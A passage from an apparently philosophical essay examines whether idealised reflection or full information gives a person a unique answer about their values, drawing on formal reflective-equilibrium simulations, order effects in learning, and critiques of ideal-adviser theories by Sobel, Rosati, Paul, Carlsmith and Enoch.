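The fourth sentence is a general principle, that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. It implies Fred's judgements about the judge and the bridge but contradicts his judgement about the switch.

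Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Fred first looks for the best theory, given his three judgements. He could treat each judgement as a principle of its own, which gives a Z of 0.909. The general principle alone contradicts one of the judgements, but it gives a Z of 0.942 because a single principle is much more systematic, so he adopts it. He then looks for the best commitments given that theory, and reverses his judgement about the switch. His commitments now all fit the theory, and he has reached a full equilibrium.

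This result depends on the weights. Freivogel also uses weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, which make systematicity matter much less and faithfulness much more. The table shows the results for Fred's main options under both sets of weights.

| Where Fred ends up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z with 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | Z with 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the principle and reverses his judgement about the switch | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | **0.9938** | 0.9725 |
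| Keeps all three judgements as separate principles and rejects the general one | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9125 | **0.9750** |
| Accepts the principle but keeps his judgement about the switch | 0.9375 | 1 | 1 | 0.9656 | 0.9713 |

With the second set of weights, Fred keeps his judgement about the switch and rejects the general principle. This is also a full equilibrium, and the process reaches it directly from the same three judgements. Reversing the judgement lowers his score by a sixteenth of the weight on faithfulness, while keeping it as a separate principle lowers his score by a quarter of the weight on systematicity. Keeping it is therefore best whenever faithfulness and account each have more than four times the weight of systematicity.

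No ties occur in either case, so each set of weights gives Fred exactly one answer, but the two answers are opposite. If both sets are admissible, Fred has no unique result about the switch, and running the method with only one set would not reveal this. The margin with the second set is only 0.0025, but Fred's conclusion about killing the workman doesn't come in degrees.

### How often one method gives one answer

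Freivogel used the model to measure how often a starting point leads to only one end point. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. For each set he drew two random starting positions, which made 26,000 set-ups. He kept the weights at 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. When there was a tie, the program followed every branch.

Of the 26,000 set-ups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. Of those, 10,440 (77%) led to exactly one, and the rest led to several. Freivogel leaves out the set-ups that never reached a full equilibrium, arguing that a state with room for improvement is no evidence against the method at its best. That seems fair for a question about idealised reflection. Counting every set-up, though, only 40% led to exactly one full equilibrium.

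Beisbart and colleagues give an example in which one person could reach either of two answers. The person accepts sentences 3 to 7 and is undecided about two rival principles. The first principle implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 6. The second implies 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts 4. Each principle implies three of the five accepted sentences and contradicts one, so nothing in the model favours either, and the person's conclusion depends on a random choice. The two possible conclusions have only sentence 5 in common.

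The starting point mattered much more. Freivogel compared 2,444 pairs of set-ups. The two set-ups in each pair had the same arguments but different starting positions, and each set-up led to exactly one full equilibrium. The two end points were the same in 648 pairs (27%). He treats the members of a pair as two people, but they could equally be Fred at thirty and Fred at forty. On that reading, the figure counts against the idea that the starting date makes no difference. It is probably too pessimistic for the real Fred, because his views at thirty and forty would resemble each other more than two random positions do, and Freivogel found that similar starting points tend to lead to similar end points.

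In a further test, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and ran the model from all 2,186 possible starting positions in each. A median of 870 positions per set reached a full equilibrium, but the median number of different equilibria was only 22. Reflection therefore removed a great deal of variety, but it didn't settle any sentence, since in all 30 sets every sentence was accepted in some end points and denied in others.

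The possible end points for a single starting position included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 cases. If real reflection were like the model, McPherson would be wrong to say that nothing about a person's final equilibrium is even minimally determinate.

However, the model leaves out most of what McPherson and Bonevac had in mind. Freivogel notes that ties are its only source of path dependence. At every step, the person considers every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at once, so they never take up judgements in an order that could matter. The 23% of cases with several end points occur even though the model removes the effects of order and fixes the weights.

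### Changing the method

Freivogel also repeated his tests with four other sets of weights. The table lists the weights in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness.

| Weights | Exactly one end point from one start | Same end point from two different starts | Median number of different end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 16 |
| 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 55 |
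| 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 33 |
| 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 32 |

The share of starting points with exactly one end point hardly changes, but this doesn't show how much the choice of weights matters to a single person. Each row measures only how often one method leads to a single end point. The table doesn't show how often a person reaches the same end point with both the first and second sets of weights. In the trolley example, Fred doesn't, and the last column suggests that he is not unusual. If one set of weights allows about 16 end points and another about 55, many of the 55 can't be among the 16.

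The most thorough comparison of methods is Freivogel and Cacean's *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024). They varied the weights in steps of 0.1, which gives 36 combinations, and compared four versions of the model. Two versions use the original squared measures and two use linear ones, so that account, for example, is 1 minus the share of mismatches rather than 1 minus its square. The versions also differ in how many options the person considers. In the original model, the person compares all possible theories or sets of commitments at each step, whereas in the piecemeal versions they can change their attitude to only one sentence at a time. With 200 sets of arguments and 20 starting positions for each, there were 576,000 set-ups.

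In 58% of the set-ups, more than one combination of commitments and theory tied for the highest Z. This figure isn't directly comparable with Freivogel's 23%, because it covers many more weights and counts every best state, including those that are not full equilibria or that the person could never reach from where they started.

The number of places where the process can stop depends on the weights and the version together. These are the averages for two extreme sets of weights:

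| Version of the model | Mostly systematicity (0.1 / 0.8 / 0.1) | Mostly account (0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared measures, everything at once | 17 | 1 |
| Linear measures, everything at once | 7 | 1 |
| Squared measures, one sentence at a time | 5 | 4 |
| Linear measures, one sentence at a time | 1 | 4 |

Results vary widely between set-ups, especially around the average of 17. No version consistently gives the fewest end points, because changing one sentence at a time reduces their number when systematicity dominates and increases it when account does. If one version reaches 17 end points and another reaches only one, they cannot produce the same full set of possible conclusions.

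A process with few end points can still stop short of the best state. Over all the weights, 76% of the end points in the original version were best states by the model's own score, compared with 45% in the piecemeal version with linear measures and 33% in the one with squared measures. Someone who revises one belief at a time can easily get stuck in a position that no single change would improve but a larger rethink would. They would feel settled, but they would have reached only the temporary kind of equilibrium and would move on if they reflected more thoroughly.

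Freivogel and Cacean remark that nobody has given a reason for squaring the measures. That choice can decide Fred's case even with the weights fixed. Suppose the weights are 0.42, 0.18 and 0.40. With squared measures, the general principle is again the best theory for Fred's three judgements (a Z of 0.956, against 0.953 for three separate principles), so he adopts it and then reverses his judgement about the switch. With linear measures, the three separate principles score higher (0.879 against 0.864), and he keeps the judgement. Both results are full equilibria. It is hard to imagine what fact about Fred could determine whether to square the measures.

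### One case at a time

In all of these models, Fred starts with the whole topic. Philosophers more often think of one case, compare it with their principle, and then think of another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter modelled that process.

In the model, a case is a string of yes/no features, such as YYYN. A rule has a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features on which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. The person has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some cases. If the intuition agrees with the rule, the person files the case and moves on. If it doesn't, they can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, or change the rule's tolerance or central case.

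Suppose Fred's rule has YYYN as its central case and a tolerance of a quarter, so that it covers YYYN and the four cases that differ from it in one feature. The first case he considers is NYYY, which differs in two features but which he feels he should accept. He has several options, all of them legitimate:

- If he suppresses the intuition, he keeps his old rule and rejects NYYY.
- If he raises the tolerance to a half, the rule now covers 11 of the 16 possible cases instead of 5.
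- If he moves the central case by one feature, he can move it to NYYN or to YYYY. Both new rules cover NYYY, but they disagree about 6 of the 16 cases.

If Fred has no intuition about any other case, he sorts the rest by whichever rule he now has and reaches equilibrium. One conflict can thus lead him to four end points, two of which he could reach by the same strategy.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with groups of ten people who did not talk to each other. When the ten started with different rules, they ended in nearly ten different equilibria. When they started with the same rule, they reached fewer equilibria but still diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each intuition could create another conflict and so another choice about how to resolve it. The number of equilibria stayed low only when the ten also considered the cases in the same order,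 had the same proportion of intuitive cases, agreed on which features mattered most and favoured the same way of resolving conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that even people with the same rule, intuitions and order of cases may not converge.

They present this as a result about communities, but it applies at least as much to ten runs of Fred. Surprisingly, someone with firm views on many cases has a less definite equilibrium in this model than someone with firm views on few.

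Part of the explanation is that people in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model never reopen a case once they have accepted or rejected it, much as in List's model of accepting propositions one at a time. The effects of early accidents are therefore permanent. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to guarantee that everyone reaches an equilibrium. They see a trade-off, because people who can reopen anything may never finish, while people who can't are more likely to end up with different views. Beisbart and colleagues' model partly escapes this trade-off. Its users reconsider everything at every step and still always finish, but only because they have all the sentences at the outset and a fixed score for judging which changes are improvements. Anyone who picks a different score may reach a different result.

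### How far the simulations reach

Seven sentences allow 2,187 different positions, counting the empty one, but a real question is much bigger. Freivogel mentions an application of reflective equilibrium to the precautionary principle with more than a hundred elements, which would allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ positions. He expects more ties on larger topics, so he expects real reflection to converge less often than the model does.

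He may be right, but Freivogel and Cacean found no clear link between the number of sentences and the number of best states, though they only went from six sentences to nine. Exact ties also arise partly because Beisbart and colleagues kept the model simple by treating all commitments as equally firm. If the person torn between two rival principles cared slightly more about sentence 3 than about sentence 7, the tie would disappear and they would have one equilibrium. But a very small difference in firmness would then decide between two conclusions that have almost nothing in common, and anyone trying to extrapolate the person's preferences would have to measure that difference correctly.

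The random arguments are harder to assess. Real moral arguments have subject matter, and people's convictions are usually somewhat coherent before they start to reflect. Baumgaertner and Lassiter tested something like this by giving the intuitions a pattern, so that people felt they should accept a case only if it had a certain feature. The pattern made people converge more often when they had few intuitions, but made no noticeable difference when they had many. Nobody has run a comparable test on Beisbart and colleagues' model, where a pattern in the starting commitments might help more because the person sees all of them together.

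A more basic limit of Beisbart and colleagues' model is that its stock of sentences and arguments never grows. Fred can't think of a new principle or discover an argument he had missed, and no experience can change what he is inclined to judge. The model's equilibria are therefore final only for someone who has already heard everything. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, Fred would have to get to that point, and he would have to hear the arguments in some order.

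## Full information and the order of experience

The order in which Fred hears the arguments need not matter if they change only his beliefs. Full information is therefore the most natural way to seek a single answer. If Fred had all the facts, perhaps he would want the same things under every admissible method. Every account from Sidgwick's to Railton's requires something like full information.

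### When only beliefs change

In Bayesian updating, the standard theory of learning from evidence, each new fact multiplies a person's odds. Suppose Fred gives even odds that the firm behind offer C will survive the next few years. He learns that it has won a big contract, which is three times as likely for a firm that will survive as for one that will fail, so he multiplies his odds by three. He also learns that its finance director has resigned, which is four times as likely at a firm that will fail, so he divides his odds by four. Whichever news he hears first, he ends with odds of 3 to 4, a 43% chance of survival.

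The two facts may be related (perhaps the director resigned over the contract), in which case the size of each step depends on which fact comes first. The end point is still the same in either order, because it depends only on how probable the two facts are together if the firm will survive, and how probable they are together if it will fail.

Order can matter when the evidence is uncertain. In the standard theory, Fred becomes certain of each fact he learns. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases in which the evidence leaves Fred uncertain. Fred gives the doubtful claim a new probability and adjusts his other beliefs to match. Suppose he thinks it 50% likely that the director has resigned. A phone call on a bad line moves him to 80%, and a second call moves him to 30%. If he had moved to 30% first and then to 80%, he would have ended at 80% instead.

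Marc Lange replied in 2000 that swapping the numbers does not swap the experiences behind them. The second call took Fred from odds of 4 to 1 down to 3 to 7, cutting his odds by a factor of 28/3. Had he taken that call first, it would have cut even odds to 3 to 28 (about 10%). The other call would then have multiplied his odds by four, to 3 to 7 again (30%). Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, argues that this defence fails because it implies that Jeffrey's rule takes a worse kind of input than standard updating does. The dispute matters for people who are only partly informed. A fully informed Fred knows whether the director resigned, so the exception does not apply to him.

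The standard theory assumes that Fred immediately sees everything that follows from what he knows, so it covers new facts better than new arguments.

### What the facts leave open

If Fred's ends are fixed and consistent, knowing all the facts is enough to give a single answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a robot, Clippy, whose program has a slot for its goal, which is filled with "maximise paperclips". The more Clippy learns, in any order, the better it gets at making paperclips. But nobody needs idealised reflection to find out what Clippy values, because they can read the slot. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a jumble of desires, intuitions and habits that idealised reflection was supposed to turn into something definite.

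Carlsmith doubts that facts can settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake. He takes his reason from David Hume, who held that we can learn from facts how to achieve our ends, but not which ends to have. If what Fred knows today can't settle such a conflict, knowing everything won't settle it either. Suppose he knows the correct salaries and is still torn between living near his ageing parents and doing work he loves. With full information, he would know how many evenings he would spend with them and how each would go, but he still wouldn't know how many of those evenings it would be worth giving up for a career.

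Correcting a mistake resolves many conflicts. Fred's preferences formed a circle because of a misprinted salary, and the circle disappeared once he read the correct figure. An optimist can hope that most conflicts rest on similar mistakes. One can also hold that value is a fact, so that full information includes it. But then Fred would discover what is good for him through reflection, whereas ideal adviser theorists wanted his reflection to determine what is good for him.

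A third reply is that facts change what people care about. If Fred pictured those evenings vividly enough, he might find that he cared more about them. Brandt and Railton both ask for vivid information, presumably for this reason. But this change would be an effect of the facts on Fred, not a conclusion that follows from them. The theory of evidence does not imply that such effects are the same whatever order he learns the facts in.

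### When experience changes values

A small model shows what can happen. Let a number between −1 and +1 stand for how much Fred values something, say city life. He starts at 0. Each experience pulls him towards +1 or −1, and he moves some fraction of the remaining distance:

new value = old value + step × (pull − old value)

Suppose the step is always a half. A good week in the city followed by a bad one takes Fred from 0 to 0.5 and then to −0.25. The bad week followed by the good one takes him to −0.5 and then to +0.25. The same two weeks leave him on opposite sides of zero, depending on their order.

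More experience doesn't remove the effect of order, because the latest week always outweighs everything before it. If good and bad weeks alternate forever, he ends up swinging between +1/3 and −1/3. With five good weeks and five bad ones, he finishes at about +0.94 if the bad ones come first and −0.94 if the good ones come first.

If the steps instead shrink, so that the nth experience moves Fred only 1/n of the way, his value is the plain average of all the pulls so far, which doesn't depend on their order. Five good weeks and five bad ones leave him at 0 in any order.

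Shrinking steps are not enough, though. Suppose the first experience moves Fred half of the way, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. He settles, but where he settles depends on his early experiences.

| Size of the nth step | Good, then bad | Bad, then good | Endless alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | −0.25 | +0.25 | Swings between +1/3 and −1/3 |
| 1/n | 0 | 0 | Settles at 0 |
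| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | +0.125 | −0.125 | Settles near +0.17 if the first week is good, −0.17 if it is bad |

Whether Fred's reflection converges therefore depends on whether later experiences have less and less effect on it. How quickly their effect shrinks determines whether he reaches the same value in every order. If it doesn't shrink, the last experience determines the result, and if it shrinks too quickly, the first ones do. The order makes no difference only when every experience ends up with equal weight.

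Even equal weights guarantee this only if the number of experiences is finite. If it is infinite, Fred could have one good week, then two bad, four good, eight bad and so on, and his average would again swing between +1/3 and −1/3 without settling.

One could stipulate that an idealised Fred weighs all his experiences equally. Like taking his strongest judgements first, this removes the dependence on order by building a choice into the method. One would then have to explain why a wet weekend should count as much as the birth of a daughter. Giving each experience its own fixed weight, wherever it falls in the order, would also remove the effect of order, but those weights would need a defence.

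A single answer is easier to reach in the model than in real life, because Fred's values don't affect which experiences he has next. Carlsmith describes a man who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into crypto. The man moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Idealised reflection can remove this kind of accident by eventually giving Fred every experience. But the order of those experiences will still matter unless his values respond to them in the right way, and we would have to measure how real people's values respond.

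### Living every life

Someone might want to avoid experience altogether and have Fred's ideal adviser learn about his possible lives from descriptions. David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that full information accounts are unworkable, and his central argument starts from the claim that descriptions are not enough. Drawing on the summary by crazy88 and Muehlhauser and on a reconstruction by gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, one can set it out like this:

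1. To fix what is good for Fred, the adviser must be able to compare all the lives open to him without error.
2. The adviser can judge some of those lives only by living them.
3. Living one life can leave the adviser unable to experience another without bias.
4. So the adviser can't live them one after another and remember them all along the way.
5. The most plausible alternative is amnesia. The adviser lives each life, forgets it before the next begins, and gets all the memories back at the end.
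6. But the adviser who gets them back has a point of view that all those lives have formed. Suddenly remembering a life from there may be very unlike living it.
7. So this adviser may be unable to compare the lives properly either.

President Kennedy's assassination illustrates premise 4, because an adviser who had lived through it in one life could not be shocked by it in the next. The amnesia in step 5 is meant to remove order effects by returning the adviser to the same starting point before each life, as if we reset Fred's value to 0 before every week in the city. This works until the memories return, because whoever receives them must have some character with which to weigh them.

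Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser insane. We could require the ideal adviser to stay sane, but crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out that this may leave no candidates, because anyone similar enough to Fred to speak for him might go mad.

Gwern objects to premise 1. If an adviser must never err, hardly any moral theory survives, since one can always invent a case where it fails, such as a bomb that goes off if a certain computer program ever halts. An argument that rules out so much probably rests on too strong an assumption. This is a fair objection to Sobel's standard of success, but allowing the adviser to err does nothing to make different advisers agree.

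Torekp, a commenter on gwern's essay, is willing to leave some pairs of lives unranked. If some well-informed versions of torekp recommend life A and others recommend life B, torekp would treat A and B as incomparable. On this view, the theory survives Sobel's objection, but reflection gives no single answer for those two lives.

Premise 2 has critics too. Gwern reports that Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis, held that knowing the facts about a life is enough to assess it, without taking up its viewpoint. If Tupa is right, the adviser's information consists of beliefs, which the adviser can acquire in any order. Hume's problem would remain, because the adviser would still need some way to rank the lives.

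Stephen Campbell's 2006 master's thesis, also in gwern's survey, offers the most hopeful reply. Campbell keeps the amnesia but asks the adviser an easier question: which of two lives felt better from the inside? The adviser relives pairs of lives as often as necessary and awards two points for a win and one for a tie. Campbell expects different advisers to produce roughly the same ranking, much as people who could relive exactly the same tastes of ice cream would agree on which was nicer. He thinks how satisfying a life feels is a fact about that life, so the adviser's own character has little effect on the ranking.

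That seems plausible, but the advisers agree because they are all told to judge by satisfaction. Campbell himself allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that the adviser might not want that life for them. Railton's question is what advisers *want* for Fred, and the answer again depends on their characters.

### Too many advisers, and one who despises Fred

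Sobel also objects that there are too many voices. Fred's outlook changes over the years, so he has one ideal adviser for today, another for next year, and so on, and they may disagree. Choosing one date looks arbitrary, and combining the advisers requires a rate of exchange between them. One may also claim that they would all agree, but that claim needs a defence. (crazy88 and Muehlhauser prefer to let the advisers vote and trade in a kind of parliament.)

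Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* gives a numerical example of the disagreement. A struggling artist can go to art school and stay as he is, or go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's tastes. He rates each life from 0 to 1, where 1 is success as an artist with his present tastes and 0 is struggling as an artist with a banker's tastes. He gives his present path 0.8, because he would accept an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst in exchange for it. He gives the banker's life 0.3, but if he becomes the banker, he will give that life a 1.

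Both sets of ratings already come from ideal deliberation with full information, so more facts won't reconcile them. Voorhoeve argues that if we go by the later ratings, we ignore the artist's present interest in what sort of person he becomes. If we go by the earlier ones, we judge the banker by values he may find quite alien. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different outlooks recognise.

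The artist can at least be content with whichever life he chooses. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they don't.

Relying on Sidgwick's "now" is less arbitrary than it looks when someone is deciding what to do today, because the person as he is today has to make the decision. The artist faces a problem because his decision today also determines what kind of person he will be for the rest of his life.

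Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to perfection might conclude that Fred would be better off dead. We might likewise judge our own life after severe brain damage by how far we had fallen instead of by what it was still like to live. Gwern dismisses this as treating the adviser too much like a human being. That is a good answer if the adviser is a computation, but Railton's A+ is supposed to be a version of the actual person. The objection also doesn't depend on disagreement, since all of Fred's advisers could agree that he would be better off dead and their single answer would still be a poor guide to his good.

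### An adviser with no character

The philosopher Connie Rosati questioned whether an ideal adviser is even possible. Norlin (1995) reviewed her 1995 article, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, under the same title. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means cultivating certain sensibilities or suppressing them, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change the tastes one chooses with. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that no personality remained to prefer one to the other.

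An adviser with a definite character can choose, but one with a different character might have chosen differently. Taking the character away removes that source of disagreement, but it also leaves the adviser unable to choose. This is a problem for anyone who wants idealised reflection to give a single answer.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a similar argument in both Sobel and Rosati and thinks it succeeds against the usual versions of the theory. The argument is that to compare conflicting ways of experiencing an event, the adviser would have to experience it in all those ways at once. Campbell sensibly replies that people can compare chocolate and strawberry even though nobody can fully taste both at the same moment. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the adviser is hard to imagine but not impossible, and adds that Rosati might accept a theory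 in which "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing. But a mind with limited capacity has to leave some things out, and what it leaves out could easily depend on what it took in first.

Rosati also objects that, even if the adviser could exist, it is unclear why Fred should listen. Someone without much empathy may not be moved by what an empathetic adviser wants for them, just as a person who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover recommends it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* identifies the same worry behind desire-based theories in general, which start from the intuition that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person living it.

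This objection relies on the principle that nothing is good for a person unless they could care about it. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for the principle and rejects them all. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, instead answers her by counting a person's ideals among their motives. On this view, an unempathetic man who wishes he were kinder has some reason of his own to listen to a kinder adviser. That seems right, but it doesn't help with a man who has no wish to change.

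Shemmer's own argument bears more directly on order. Suppose Fred's adviser converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require, and now wants Fred to convert too. Shemmer thinks Fred could reasonably refuse. Experiences can cause the adviser to have new preferences, but they justify advice to Fred only if they show how Fred can get something he already wants or should want. An adviser who knows that a glass of gin is actually petrol can justify telling Fred not to drink it, but one who has tried vanilla ice cream and loved it can't justify recommending it if Fred has only had chocolate.

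Shemmer's restriction would exclude most of what makes order matter. It allows advice like that in the petrol case, which depends on beliefs and existing ends, and rules out conversions and new tastes, which can depend on the order of experiences. But an adviser who can't recommend vanilla ice cream is of little use, and Shemmer himself concludes that what remains falls short of what we ordinarily mean by well-being.

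### Transformative experience

In *Becoming a Vampire*, L. A. Paul (2014) asks how anyone could rationally decide to have an experience that they can't imagine beforehand and that will change who they are. Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires and love it. They drink the blood of cows and chickens, and one tells you, "I'd never go back, even if I could." But they can't explain to a human what it is like.

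Paul distinguishes two ways such an experience can transform you. It is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned otherwise. Tasting durian, a pungent Asian fruit, does this. If you have never had it, you can't choose between durian and pineapple for breakfast by asking which taste you prefer. An experience is *personally* transformative if it changes what you care about. Becoming a vampire is transformative in both ways, and Paul thinks the same of having a first child, or of getting a cochlear implant after building a life in the Deaf community. She advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become.

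The paper *Choosing to be changed* mentions several replies to Paul's problem. Pettigrew, and Dougherty and colleagues, hold that ordinary decision theory can handle outcomes of unknown value as it handles other uncertainty. Harman thinks we can learn enough from other people's testimony. These replies are fairly convincing in the durian case. Idealised reflection settles that case anyway, because an adviser who has tasted both fruits knows which is nicer.

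The choice to become a vampire is harder, even for an adviser who has been one. Paul points out that your friends who have become vampires now have vampires' preferences. Their unanimous praise might mean that being a vampire is wonderful, or only that becoming one makes people like it. You can use decision theory to assign probabilities to how you would feel afterwards, but someone still has to decide how much the vampire's feelings count compared with the human's.

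*Choosing to be changed* proposes that people rely on who they already are. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering aid work in a Syrian hospital. She can't know what it will be like or how it will change her, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a good reason to go. This advice is attractive and, like Sidgwick's "now", ties the answer to Julia's present commitments. It gives her a single answer if those commitments all favour the same choice. But if she also has a sick father at home, her identities as a doctor and as a daughter favour different choices.

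### The egoist's novel and the galaxy-sized mind

Carlsmith asks which experiences belong in "full information". Suppose a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. If ideal reflection includes reading the novel, you end up thinking that it opened your eyes. Otherwise, you can go on thinking of it as brainwashing. You already know what the novel would do to you, so predicting its effect doesn't settle whether ideal reflection includes reading it.

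Suppose that people who spend time in a bliss-producing machine usually come out believing that nothing else is as good. They may have learned something about bliss, or they may have become addicted and endorse their addiction.

One might exclude persuasion that would have worked whatever its message, since a speaker who could convince you of anything is a dubious influence. But Carlsmith notes that people become attached to their home town and family in much the same way, and would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The test also doesn't exclude the novel, which may convert people because of its content.

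The novel's effect might depend on whether it comes first or last, as in the model of city life, or it might prevail in every order. Carlsmith imagines an idea that takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. Every order would then lead to the same answer, but he would still suspect that something had gone wrong.

Knowing everything would take a mind very different from that of the novel's reader, who is still recognisably human. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This larger self's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. They compute something that the present Carlsmith has no concept for. His larger self tells him that it is a bit like happiness, but that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no". Carlsmith could create a world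 of happy puppies instead, but his larger self warns him that this would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

In Yudkowsky's terms, the distance here is close to the longest possible. There may also be many such minds, and another galaxy-sized Joe, just as well informed, might prefer the puppies. David Velleman argued in 1988 that nobody could come to know everything without large psychological changes, and that many different changes might make this possible, each leaving the person with different desires.

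Carlsmith compares this with asking what an ant would want if it had full information. One could presumably start with an ant and build any number of different godlike minds, but it would be odd to let any of them decide what the ant really values. Unlike the ant, Fred has opinions about how he would like to change, which may help.

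## Whether a person's own standards can pick the method

Fred's opinions about how he would like to change might settle which extrapolation method is right for him. If he trusts a long walk alone more than an evening of argument, we could say his volition is whatever he would want after the walks. Carlsmith discusses this proposal alongside two others. One is to find a method that is right for everybody, whatever they think of it. The other is to use the method Fred would favour after idealised reflection. If any of these proposals picked out exactly one method, it wouldn't matter that other methods gave different answers, because they would be the wrong methods for Fred.

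### A method that is right for everybody

A method that did nothing except correct mistakes would have a good claim to be right for everybody. Carlsmith describes several people whose present wishes seem to need correcting, among them these four:

- Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot that mischievous aliens have built.
- Denny knows that $10,000 would probably save several lives, and is about to spend it on a grand piano. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would give the money away.
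- Ernesto has a hand stuck under a boulder and will die unless he cuts it off. He can't face doing it, though he would want himself to if he could step back and think dispassionately.
- Giovanni believes that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy such a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would give up the last.

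Only Alfred is mistaken about the facts, and any method that informs him will correct the mistake. Denny has the facts and needs to feel more, whereas Ernesto needs to feel less. If everyone reflected calmly, Ernesto would save his life, but Denny would buy the piano. If everyone reflected with strong emotion, Denny would give the money away, but Ernesto would die. If we prescribe strong emotion for Denny and calm for Ernesto, we are choosing the method because we like the result.

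On the theories at issue, the result of the right method is what makes something good for Denny, so there is no independent truth against which we could check whether calm or agitation is more accurate. We can check whether calm witnesses remember a robbery better than frightened ones, because the robbery happened in a certain way whatever anyone remembers. Arthur Ripstein concluded from the lack of an independent truth that nobody could choose between possible idealisations without looking at their results, and that judging the results takes an independent standard. Sobel (2009) quotes this conclusion in *Subjectivism and Idealization* in order to dispute it.

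Giovanni's case raises the same difficulty about simplicity. If he drops his third belief, he keeps both of his verdicts about the children but has to explain why distance matters. If he dropped the verdict about the distant child instead, his view would be simpler but much more demanding. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, such choices depend on the weights. Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that we could borrow the balance between simplicity and fidelity that works in subjects like physics, where we can check the answers. Carlsmith replies that simplicity may be useful in physics because the truth there is often simple, but that this gives us no reason to want it where there is no truth to find.

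One could test the balance on Giovanni himself by hiding half of his judgements and seeing which weights best predict them from the other half, much as scientists do with their data. But this test would favour whichever weights best reproduce what Giovanni already thinks, including anything he would want to correct.

Full information is still the most promising candidate. Carlsmith's reason is that a fully informed Fred can't put off a decision in the hope of learning more about the world. That is a good reason to inform Fred, but he may remain as torn as ever between his parents and his career.

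### Enoch's challenge

In his 2005 article "Why Idealize?", David Enoch questioned whether to idealise desires at all. If a person's desires determine what is good for them, why consult improved desires instead of the ones they have?

Enoch compared idealising with looking after a watch. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading made it that time, a dirty watch would be just as accurate. Similarly, if something is good for Fred whether or not he wants it, and information helps him detect this, it makes sense to inform him before asking what he wants. But if his wanting something makes it good for him, it is hard to see what is wrong with his uninformed wants.

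Enoch concluded that these theories face a dilemma. A theory that relies on actual desires has a clear rationale but gives hopeless answers, such as that box A is good for Fred. A theory that relies on idealised desires gives better answers, but Enoch could find no rationale for it that didn't assume an independent truth about value. He thought that giving the right answers was not enough, because one could in principle construct many theories that do so.

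Sobel replies that information ensures that a person's desire is for what they would actually get. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, but the real one would be miserable. Information would correct her beliefs about what the marriage would be like, but whether it is good for her can still depend on what she wants once she knows.

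Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste affects the first. They can do all this blind, so that nobody steers the test towards a favourite. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

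He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch thought they were, because these theories want a person's good to have some hold on the person as they actually are. But someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, and would love it, need not find it alien. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and don't feel that the desires they then form are somebody else's.

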